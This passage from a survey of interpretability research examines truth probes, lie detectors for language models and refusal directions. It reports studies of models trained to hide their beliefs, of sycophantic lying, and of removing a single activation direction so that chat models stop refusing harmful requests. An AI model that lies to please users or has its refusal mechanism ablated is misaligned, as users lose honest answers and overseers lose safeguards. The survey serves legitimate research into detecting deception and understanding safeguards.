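Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss cannot distinguish knowledge from other properties. Take any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether they mention an animal. Let *h* be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and define a probe by *p*(yes) = *h* and *p*(no) = 1 − *h*. The consistency term is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0. The confidence term is also 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is always 0. In the animal example, the probe therefore achieves the minimum loss of 0 by answering "yes" to exactly the questions that mention an animal.

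Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for imperfect ones. If a probe outputs 0.8 and 0.3 for a question, replacing these numbers with 0.2 and 0.7 changes the answer from "yes" to "no". The loss stays the same, as long as the confidence term treats outputs near 1 the same way as outputs near 0. Making this change for selected questions can turn any probe into a probe for any other property without changing its loss.

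The theorems show that such probes exist, but they may not be linear, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested what the method finds in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, pairs of texts containing the same film review, one followed by "positive" and the other by "negative". When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of both texts in each pair, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Principal components and a standard clustering method mostly sorted the reviews by the added word, as did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. Some of these probes sorted by the added word with 100% accuracy.

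This result is surprising because both texts in a pair end with the same word. A direction that tracked only the word would give both texts the same reading, which the consistency term penalises. The probe needs a direction that gives high readings for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed". This feature is a product of two simpler ones, like the colour of an Othello disc, and the model's activations evidently contain it.

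In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character's opinion, again chosen at random, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the content of the review. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may be detecting only whether the word in Alice's sentence matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than an opinion.

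That explanation doesn't work for their third experiment, in which Alice gave no opinion on the text to be classified. The prompt described her as an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. On such texts, almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's answer, though they did well on other topics. The evidence is less consistent here, since the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct topic. The effect was also absent in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions. In the experiment with stated opinions, that model's probes matched Alice's view only when it was repeated several times.

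### When a reading counts as a belief

CCS can fail even without an inserted distractor. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, applied it to LLaMA-30B with simple statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The loss was low, between 0.003 and 0.013 in the runs they report in detail, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect negation. Normalisation should have prevented this. These particular probes had a hidden layer, and equal averages hide a difference only from linear probes, but Levinstein and Herrmann had similar results with other settings. (Supervised truth probes also have trouble with negation.)

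They argue that stricter logical tests would not be enough either. Consider the property of being true and commonly believed. For any statement *x*,

P(*x* is true and commonly believed) + P(*x* is false or not commonly believed) = 1

This property is therefore as consistent under negation as truth is, and the same holds if we replace "commonly believed" with any other property. Requiring a probe to obey all the laws of probability would exclude some candidates, but many would remain.

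Even accurate outputs need not be the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. By reversing his predictions, this person can make excellent forecasts, which depend entirely on what the uncle says but are not what he believes. He also buys shares according to his own predictions. They therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property:

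- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the model uses the pattern to do its task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern can be wrong about the property.

The reversed forecasts do not meet the condition of use. A CCS probe's outputs also poorly measure the model's confidence. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 even if the model is unsure.

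Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, later proposed four criteria for belief representations: accuracy, coherence, use, and uniformity, meaning that the model represents truth the same way across different subjects. CCS optimises only one part of coherence. Burns and colleagues measured accuracy, and their transfer tests are some evidence of uniformity, but showing that the model uses the representation would require intervening on the model.

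Some critics think the search is misguided because a language model only predicts the next token and so has no beliefs to find. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that tracking what is true may be a good way to predict text, so whether models do so is an empirical question. Some accounts of belief don't require an internal representation. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked only at outputs. They found that, for highly capable models, a single degree of belief inferred from some of a model's answers predicts its responses to new prompts well. Such models could have beliefs in this sense even if no single direction represents them.

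### Choosing among the candidates

In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge..." Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), Burns thought that a future model might represent both what is true and what a human would say, and that CCS could find either. He did not claim that CCS had found beliefs. He proposed listing all the truth-like features and then using further tests to identify the model's own view. This would be practical only if there were few such features, which he expected because a model is unlikely to represent what Bill Gates would think of a statement unless the prompt mentions him.

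Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps to predict text from the internet, and all of these sets of beliefs would be consistent under negation. Kenton's *Discussion*, a post about the paper, gives a probability of over 95% that CCS will not be directly helpful for aligning AI systems, and 70% that consistency-based methods in general will not be.

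Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tried to count the truth-like directions by training one CCS probe after another, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 probes, and even untrained random probes averaged about 75% on some easy datasets. Burns replied that 20 directions need not mean 20 different features, because many different planes can separate the same two clusters. Roger also found that removing the mean difference between true and false texts reduced every probe to chance accuracy, which suggested to Burns that there was really only one feature. But the theorem behind LEACE predicts this result however many features there are, so the result can't show whether there is one or several.

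*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) provides the defenders' best evidence. It tested probes on models trained to give false answers in certain contexts. Probes trained on middle layers in truthful contexts, with or without labels, also worked well in untruthful ones. The models evidently still represented the right answer when they gave a false one.

It is unclear how far this extends to other models. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hide their beliefs, after using the models' written reasoning to check those beliefs. Two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

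Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the search in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They sort activations into clusters and normalise within each to remove prominent distractors, such as the words "Banana" and "Shed". This improved accuracy in several settings, but the method cannot distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

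*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) tests whether CCS probes in 16 models treat harmful statements and their harmless counterparts as opposites. In the models where they did, replacing "not" with a meaningless string made the scores worse, so the probes were not just detecting an extra word. They could still have been responding to how pleasant a statement sounds.

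Schouten and Bloem found such a case. They replaced the CCS loss with a calculation that ranks all directions by how strongly the two texts in each pair differ along them. On COPA, a dataset of questions about causes and effects, two directions stood out. The top one separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. The second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS probe. Schouten and Bloem regard this as an advantage of their method because it reveals when a dataset contains more than one contrast. But they identified the sentiment direction by reading examples and the truth direction by comparing its readings with the labels. If they had relied on consistency and prominence alone, they would have chosen the sentiment direction.

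## True and false statements

Labels identify which of several contrasts in a dataset corresponds to truth, so they would have prevented a mistake like choosing the sentiment direction on COPA. But they do this only for the labelled dataset. A direction that separates true from false statements about cities may fail on statements about numbers, or on lies. Early results suggested that large models have one truth direction for all topics. Later results suggest that they have many, which classify some kinds of statement the same way and others differently.

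### Simple statements about cities, words and numbers

Marks and Tegmark took "truth" to mean only whether a factual statement is correct. They left out answers to questions, dishonest opinions, and falsehoods that a model produces on request. They also kept the statements simple ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"), so that a probe's failure was unlikely to come from the model's ignorance. Each of their main datasets had a fixed template:

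- "The city of [city] is in [country]", and a version with "is not in"
- "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", and a version with "does not mean"
- "*x* is larger than *y*", and separately "*x* is smaller than *y*"
- two statements about cities joined by "and", or by "or"

Before training any probe, they plotted each dataset along its first two principal components. In the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2, true and false statements formed separate groups, and the first component for cities also separated true from false statements in several other datasets. In the 13B model, however, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions, while in the 70B model they shared a direction. The 7B model grouped these comparisons by superficial features, such as whether the word "eighty" occurred.

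Marks and Tegmark suggest that a second feature is involved, such as how closely the two things in a statement are associated. In plain statements about cities, a close association goes with truth, but in negated statements such as "The city of Beijing is not in China" it goes with falsehood. A probe trained on plain statements picks up both features, while training on plain and negated statements together should cancel the association. Training on both did improve transfer, mainly to negated translations. Combining "larger than" with "smaller than" statements also helped, although neither kind resembles the other datasets. In the two larger models, probes trained on that combination classified the translations with over 95% accuracy.

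A probe might also detect how probable a text is rather than whether it is true. In LLaMA-2-70B, truth and log probability correlate at 0.95 for translations and 0.85 for cities. For the negated versions the correlations are −0.89 and −0.63, because the most likely completion often makes the statement false, as when "The city of Paris is not in" is followed by "France". As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 10,000 nonfactual texts that ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token. These probes did well on translations but worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated. The models therefore represent something relevant to truth beyond plausibility.

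The effects of the interventions did not always match the accuracy of the probes. The mean difference from statements about cities moved the 13B model's answers about false translations 77% of the way, and 85% once the training data included negated statements about cities. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered the effect from 71% to 26%, even though the probe became more accurate on the same translations. The mean difference between probable and improbable texts moved the answers 70% of the way despite being a poor truth probe, so a vector that makes a model answer "TRUE" need not represent truth. The 0.95 correlation may explain part of this effect, but Marks and Tegmark list it as an open question.

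### What "not" does to a truth probe

The trouble with negation has a simple geometric description, which comes from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*. Let *τ* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for one with "not". (Linguists call this property polarity.) The activation is then roughly

*h* = *μ* + *τg* + *τpq*

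where *μ* is the average activation for that kind of statement, *g* is a general truth direction and *q* is a direction whose relation to truth depends on polarity.

| Statement | *τ* | *p* | *τp* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The last column gives the truth value each statement would have without its "not". "Paris is not in France" therefore looks like a true statement along *q*.

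The mean difference is 2(*g* + *q*) for plain statements and 2(*g* − *q*) for negated ones. Adding the two isolates *g*, and subtracting them isolates *q*. If *g* and *q* are at right angles, a probe with weights *g* + *q* gives a negated statement the reading

*τ*(|*g*|² − |*q*|²)

apart from a constant. When *g* is the longer vector, a probe trained on plain statements still works on negated ones. When both have the same length it gives no information, and when *q* is longer it ranks false statements above true ones.

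Bürger and colleagues found this two-dimensional pattern in several models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3-8B. A classifier built on it separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. The general direction also seems to keep working after further training. *Social Priors* (2026) computed it once in Qwen3-32B, from statements about cities and translations and their negations, and then applied it unchanged to 15 further-trained versions of the model. On 200 new statements, the AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00. But at a threshold strict enough to keep the false positive rate at 1%, the direction caught only half of the positives in the median model.

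Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the reversal in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction computed from plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction scored 0.954 on the negated ones. The cosine between the plain and the negated truth direction was −0.415. By the formula above, *q* was about 1.6 times as long as *g*, assuming that the two mean differences were equally long. Vicidomini also took the main direction of the differences within true-false pairs, mixing both polarities without labelling which was which. Its cosine was 0.959 with *q* and only 0.157 with *g*, so choosing the most prominent contrast would again have given the wrong direction.

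The balance between *g* and *q* changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. Its AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but in the middle layers it worked on both kinds of statement.

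They also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along each direction. At layer 7, *q* accounted for about 0.38 and *g* for about 0.10, so the formula predicts a reversed probe. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, both accounted for about 0.33. After that, *g* became dominant and *q*'s share shrank. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern belongs to a transitional stage of the computation and is not a universal property of truth. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where plain and negated statements about cities separated in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and finally in the same direction.

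The formula can describe all three stages if the lengths of *g* and *q* change, so the finding does not refute it. However, the finding shows that a result from one layer can be misleading, even if the score is perfect. Plausibly, the early layers represent whether Paris and France belong together, and "not" affects the representation only in later layers.

### Harder statements and different prompts

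Even in the middle layers, probes can transfer poorly to statements that are on the same subject but harder to check. Poulis and colleagues tested probes trained on simple statements on ones like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", which requires the same kind of knowledge as "The city of Paris is in France" but also requires counting. The probes did much worse on these. Training on a similar task with two cities did not help, since that probe had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained directly on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations did contain linear information about the answer. The two-city task probably failed as training data because a model can solve it by comparing two facts, without counting.

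Results for arithmetic were similar. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on facts about cities. It did much worse on expressions with two operations and worse still on those with three. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so some of these failures may have occurred because the models had not computed the result. Harder statements were also longer, and length may have affected the scores too.

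The probe's direction also depends on the prompt. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the direction almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. Several differently worded questions gave similar directions, which suggests that the important difference is whether the prompt asks for a judgement. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred well to facts when the prompt included such a question, with an average AUROC of 0.96, but weakly when it did not.

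A single direction also loses accuracy when it has to cover different kinds of statement. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset of factual relations, Vicidomini's single direction had an AUROC of 0.792, compared with 0.854 for a full linear probe. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the single direction fell to 0.638 and the probe to 0.841. The full probe is also one direction, but training on labels lets it combine information from the different kinds of statement.

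### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

These mixed results could mean that models have no general truth direction, or that a probe trained on one kind of statement does not find it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They propose that the same activations contain fully general truth directions, directions that work for only one kind of truth, and others in between, and that a probe trained on one domain finds some combination of them.

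They tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, with five kinds of truth:

- definitional: "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- logical: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
- fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical: "I told the jury the correct information", with a verdict on whether this is wrong

Each of the first four sets had about 1,200 statements, half of them false. Another language model wrote the statements, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand. The ethical set had 4,000 examples from an existing dataset.

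They added two kinds of lies. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model a science or mathematics question and recorded its answer. They then asked again, with an introduction in which the user claimed to be an expert and named an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched from its first answer to the user's. In the matching honest example, the same user favoured the model's original answer. The model switched on only 8.5% of questions, and less often when its first answer had been correct.

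In the other kind, expectation-inverted lying, the prompt began with the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". A false statement then does what the user asked, so Ying and colleagues labelled false statements honest and true ones lies.

All the probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on their own domain. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, and the probe for definitional truth reached 0.99 on empirical truth. On the two kinds of lie, these probes were barely better than guessing, at about 0.55. Probes trained on lies didn't work on the kinds of truth either. The one for sycophantic lies scored 0.60 on definitional truth, and the one for inverted lies scored about 0.28 across the five kinds of truth. A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

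Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction existed all along. This is correct under their definition, which counts any direction that accurately separates truth from falsehood. But such a direction need not correspond to a single feature in the model. Suppose that factual truth changes the activation along (1, 0) and sycophantic lying changes it along (0, 1). A probe trained on either domain will have an AUROC of 0.5 on the other. A probe with weights (1, 1) will classify both domains perfectly, but only because it adds together two unrelated detectors.

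The labels make such a sum more likely, because no everyday concept obviously covers all the domains as labelled. A probe that detected only literal truth would have an AUROC near 0 on the inverted lies, where true statements count as dishonest. The joint probe does well there, so it must detect something else. It also cannot simply detect whether the model disappoints the user, because a sycophantic lie gives the user the expected answer and an inverted lie does not.

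To show that directions differ in generality, Ying and colleagues used the erasure methods from the work on gender. They applied iterative nullspace projection to all domains together and found five general directions at right angles to one another. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical truth to 100% on lies about insider trading. After removing these and other shared directions, they could still find directions that were accurate in one domain and near chance in the rest. Erasing one kind of truth with LEACE left the others perfectly readable, but probes trained on them now worked in some domains and failed in others. These results are good evidence that the domains share information unevenly, but weaker evidence for five separate general features, because each of the five directions could again be a sum.

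### Predicting transfer from geometry

If two probes have similar directions, one might expect each to work on the other's data. The ordinary cosine is a poor guide to this. Across pairs of domains it explained 56% of the variation in transfer (*R*² = 0.56), and it was close to zero even for some pairs that transferred almost perfectly. Ying and colleagues replaced it with a cosine that takes the test data into account:

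cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) = *w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B / √(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A × *w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B)

Here *w*_A and *w*_B are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure, called the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, explained 98% of the variation.

For example, the probes *w*_A = (1, 3) and *w*_B = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem nearly opposed. But if the first entry of the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is (100 − 0.09)/(100 + 0.09), or about 0.998. The probes differ only in the weight they give the second entry, which hardly varies, so they rank the examples almost identically. Real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others. In this study they had 8,192 entries, but nearly all their variation lay in fewer than 200 dimensions.

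The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data, because the formula's numerator is the covariance of those readings and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. It therefore stays the same under the changes of coordinates that led Yao and colleagues to distrust ordinary angles.

It also makes the 98% less surprising. The probe trained on the test domain ranks that domain's examples almost perfectly, so any probe whose readings correlate with its readings will rank them well too. The calculation needs a probe trained on the test domain, so it can't show in advance whether a probe will fail on a kind of lie for which there are no labelled examples. Its main use is to explain why earlier researchers found truth directions that looked perpendicular but transferred well.

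### What chat training changes, and what steering does

Companies turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by further training. Ying and colleagues found that sycophantic lies are closer to other falsehoods in base models than in chat models. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth, excluding ethics, had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, the probe directions showed a similar change only when the researchers penalised large weights more strongly.

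They suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison does not test that. Training that rewards agreement could make a model sycophantic and also change its activations, without the change in activations causing the sycophancy.

They also steered Llama 8B with these directions on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the ratio of the probability of the correct answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one domain raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which raises the ratio by about 5%. The general direction lowered the logarithm by 0.07, which lowers the ratio by about 7%. The effects were about twice as large on questions where the model was already confident, and close to zero where it gave the wrong answer a higher probability.

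A direction that distinguishes true from false statements in every domain therefore made factual answers slightly worse. Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. The general direction may be a sum of specific directions, with only the specific ones influencing the output. It also includes variation from sycophancy, which is irrelevant to factual questions, and the direction specific to sycophancy made the answers even worse. If the second explanation is right, the result depends partly on their choice of test, and the directions might rank differently on a test of sycophancy. Marks and Tegmark found far larger effects, but their models only had to label a given statement as true or false.

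### A sentence about the probe

Ying and colleagues warn that even a probe trained on many domains may miss new kinds of lies. Jansma (2026) argues in *Truth is not a direction* that no probe can be right about every statement. One counterexample is "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE". This sentence is false if the probe labels it true and true if the probe labels it false, so the probe is wrong either way. The argument adapts Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for all its own sentences.

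Having the probe give a score between 0 and 1 doesn't fully solve the problem. A sentence that denies its own truth can then consistently receive 0.5, but Jansma gives the counterexample "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5", which is false if it scores 0.5 and true if it scores any lower. Letting the probe abstain doesn't fully help either. If it abstains on "The probe does not call this sentence true", the sentence is true and the probe fails to label it true, though it doesn't give it a wrong label.

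The argument is valid, but it proves less than the title suggests. It applies to any fixed procedure for judging sentences, including nonlinear ones and ones that read no activations, so it has no bearing on whether truth is a direction. It also rules out only perfect probes, and a probe could fail on every self-referential sentence of this kind while detecting every ordinary lie. Jansma trained a small probe on Qwen3.5-4B that was 94% accurate on 36 ordinary sentences and gave scattered scores to self-referential ones. The model had no information about the probe, so scattered scores would be expected even without the paradox.

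### Why a model would represent truth

Language models are pretrained without labels for which statements are true. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that keeping track of truth can still help a model predict text. If true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, a false statement makes it more likely that the next one is false too. For instance, after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, "the Earth is flat" becomes a more likely continuation.

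They looked for such clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were certainly false. If these were spread at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.090%. This evidence is indirect because annotators labelled an event "certainly false" if the article presented it as not having happened, so an entirely accurate article may contain several such events.

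Their toy model shows how much a model could gain. Each training text has four tokens, *x y x′ y′*, such as "France Paris Italy Rome". With probability *ρ*, both attributes *y* and *y′* are correct. Otherwise both are random choices from a large number *A* of attributes. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. For *y′*, there are two cases:

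- A model that knows from *y* whether the text is true has a loss of 0 on true texts and log *A* on false ones.
- A model that ignores *y* has to give the correct attribute a probability of about *ρ* and spread the rest evenly. Its loss is −log *ρ* on true texts and log *A* − log(1 − *ρ*) on false ones.

The average saving is

−*ρ* log *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log(1 − *ρ*)

which is 1 bit when half the texts are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

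A one-layer transformer can get this benefit by checking the stated attribute against the one it has memorised. In simplified form, "France" adds −France + Paris to the running total and "Paris" adds France − Paris, so the terms cancel when the text is true. "Rome" instead adds Italy − Rome, which makes the total −France + Paris + Italy − Rome. If these four vectors each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, their sum has length 2.

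So far only the length of the activation differs, and a linear probe can't use that. But transformers also normalise activations, which means rescaling them to a fixed length. Suppose every activation contains a constant part of length 1. After the whole activation is rescaled to length 1, this part still has length 1 in the true text but only 1/√5, or about 0.45, in the false one. A linear probe can now separate the two. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in their model true and false texts are linearly separable after normalisation but not before. The same rescaling makes the prediction of *y′* more confident after a true statement, which is how the model benefits.

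When 99% of its training texts were true, such a network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but the linear separation appeared only after about 7,500. Small transformers went through the same two phases when trained on pairs of CounterFact sentences that were either both true or both false.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, a full-sized model. It assigned about 4.6 times less probability to the correct answer after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding three times the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of correct answers, even after false sentences. These results fit the theory, but they don't show that large models compute truth by the same cancellation. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as only one possibility. In their toy model, the "true" attribute is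 the one that most often follows the subject in the training data, so a widespread misconception would count as true along a direction that formed this way.

### Whether answers depend on the direction

If the direction helps a model predict what kind of text comes next, its readings might also change when the model plays a character with different beliefs. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) tested truth probes in eight models under a liberal and a conservative persona. The probes gave controversial statements different probabilities depending on the persona, and all but one of the significant differences were as expected.

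A probe's readings also depend on which token it is read at. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) took the kind of probe used by Marks and Tegmark and by Bürger and colleagues, and applied it to characters who deny facts. The probe had an AUROC of 0.628 at the last token of the statement, while a version trained and read at the end-of-turn token reached 0.900. However, this second version scored 0.164 on a control for compliance, so it was not a clean measure of lying.

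None of this shows whether the model's answer depends on what the probe measures. Ghosh (2026) tested this in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, a report on the forum LessWrong. Ghosh asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time were true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' readings for these statements also moved towards "true".

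Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. If the persona had changed the answers through those directions, removing them should have undone most of the change. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences, and when light further training supplied the persona instead of a prompt.

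Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less so about the mechanism, and the tests covered only linear probes. Removing a few directions may also leave much of the information about truth behind, as happened with gender. Ying and colleagues found many perpendicular directions that could carry this information, so the models may still have used some representation of truth that the ablation missed. The experiment is still evidence against assuming that a probe whose readings follow the model's answers has found the mechanism that produces them.

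The interventions by Marks and Tegmark and by Ravfogel and colleagues don't contradict this, because a model can respond to an added truth vector without normally relying on that direction.

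## Refusing a request

Removing the truth directions in Ghosh's experiment hardly changed a model's answers. Refusal is the best-known case where removing a direction does change what a model does. Companies train chat models to decline harmful requests, usually with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". In 2024, researchers showed that removing one direction from a model's activations could largely stop it from refusing, and that adding the same direction could make it refuse. Later studies found many other directions with the same effect, and found that judging a request harmful and refusing it are partly separate inside the model.

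### One direction in 13 models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at many places in the network, which gave them a set of candidate directions. They then removed and added each candidate on separate examples and kept the one that best produced the intended effects. A probe, by contrast, usually uses the direction that classifies best.

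Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they normally refused, which is evidence that the direction is necessary for refusal. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests they normally answered, which is evidence that it is sufficient. Few directions pass both tests. Most of Xun's probe directions, for example, steered no better than random ones.

Removing a direction could also suppress refusals by damaging the model in general, so Arditi and colleagues tested abilities unrelated to refusal. Removing the direction lowered Llama-3 70B's score from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics problems. Scores on TruthfulQA fell more consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each of the five families. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to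 subjects that models refuse to discuss.

More than one direction can pass both tests. Suppose a model refuses whenever *a* + *b* is above 3, where *a* and *b* are its readings along two perpendicular directions. Harmful requests have *a* = *b* = 2 and harmless ones have *a* = *b* = 0. Removing either direction lowers the sum for a harmful request from 4 to 2 and stops the refusal. Adding 4 along either direction makes the model refuse a harmless request. Each direction is therefore necessary and sufficient in the experiment's sense. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

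### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for further directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They searched by optimisation instead of averaging activations. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop refusals without changing the answers to harmless requests. The resulting directions had fewer side effects than the mean difference. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the mean difference lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing the new direction lowered it to 51.4.

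They then searched for whole regions of such directions. A cone consists of all the vectors

*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λ_N*b*_N

where *b*₁ to *b*_N are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, and the weights λ are zero or positive, but not all zero. Two directions give a quarter of a plane, and three give one of the eight corners of ordinary space. A subspace would also include negative weights, but adding −*b*₁ should make refusal less likely, so a cone leaves them out.

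Wollschläger and colleagues tested 256 random directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model, but more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions, possibly because their activations have more entries (5,120 in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model), which leaves more room for separate directions.

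A cone is weak evidence that refusal has several mechanisms. In the example above, the model uses only the sum *a* + *b*, which depends only on position along the single direction (1, 1), but every direction between (1, 0) and (0, 1) passes both tests. For example, removing the component along (0.6, 0.8) from a harmful request's (2, 2) leaves (0.32, −0.24), whose sum is 0.08, and adding 4 × (0.6, 0.8) to a harmless request gives a sum of 5.6. In a larger space, five mutually perpendicular directions can all lie 63 degrees from the same line. A five-dimensional cone could therefore surround the only direction the model uses to decide whether to refuse.

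### Perpendicular directions that interact

If two directions *r* and *v* are at right angles, removing *v* from an activation *x* leaves the reading along *r* unchanged:

*r*·(*x* − (*v*·*x*)*v*) = *r*·*x* − (*v*·*x*)(*r*·*v*) = *r*·*x*

This holds only at the point of removal, because later layers compute from the altered activation. Suppose that *x* has a reading of 4 along *v* and 1 along *r*, and that the next layer adds half of the *v* reading to the *r* reading. The *r* reading normally rises to 3, but it stays at 1 if *v* has been removed, so removing only *v* also lowers the later *r* reading.

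Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the mean-difference direction, then removed each in turn while the model processed 128 harmful instructions. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers, so the fact that two directions are perpendicular doesn't show that they belong to separate mechanisms.

They proposed a stricter condition called representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one doesn't change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer. By penalising violations during the search, they found several directions that nearly met the condition and still suppressed refusals better than random vectors did. Each additional direction had less effect on its own. But in Gemma 2 2B, removing several together suppressed more refusals than removing one, whereas combining mean differences from different layers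 did not help. They also found that text in the prompt could weaken the reading along one of these directions without any direct edit to the activations.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal. Their evidence is stronger than the cones alone, but they would get the same results if several independent inputs fed into one final decision. In the example, *a* and *b* could come from different parts of the model, and removing both would lower the sum further than removing one. They also trained all their directions towards the same target answers, which they say may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

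### Eleven kinds of refusal, one control

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal:

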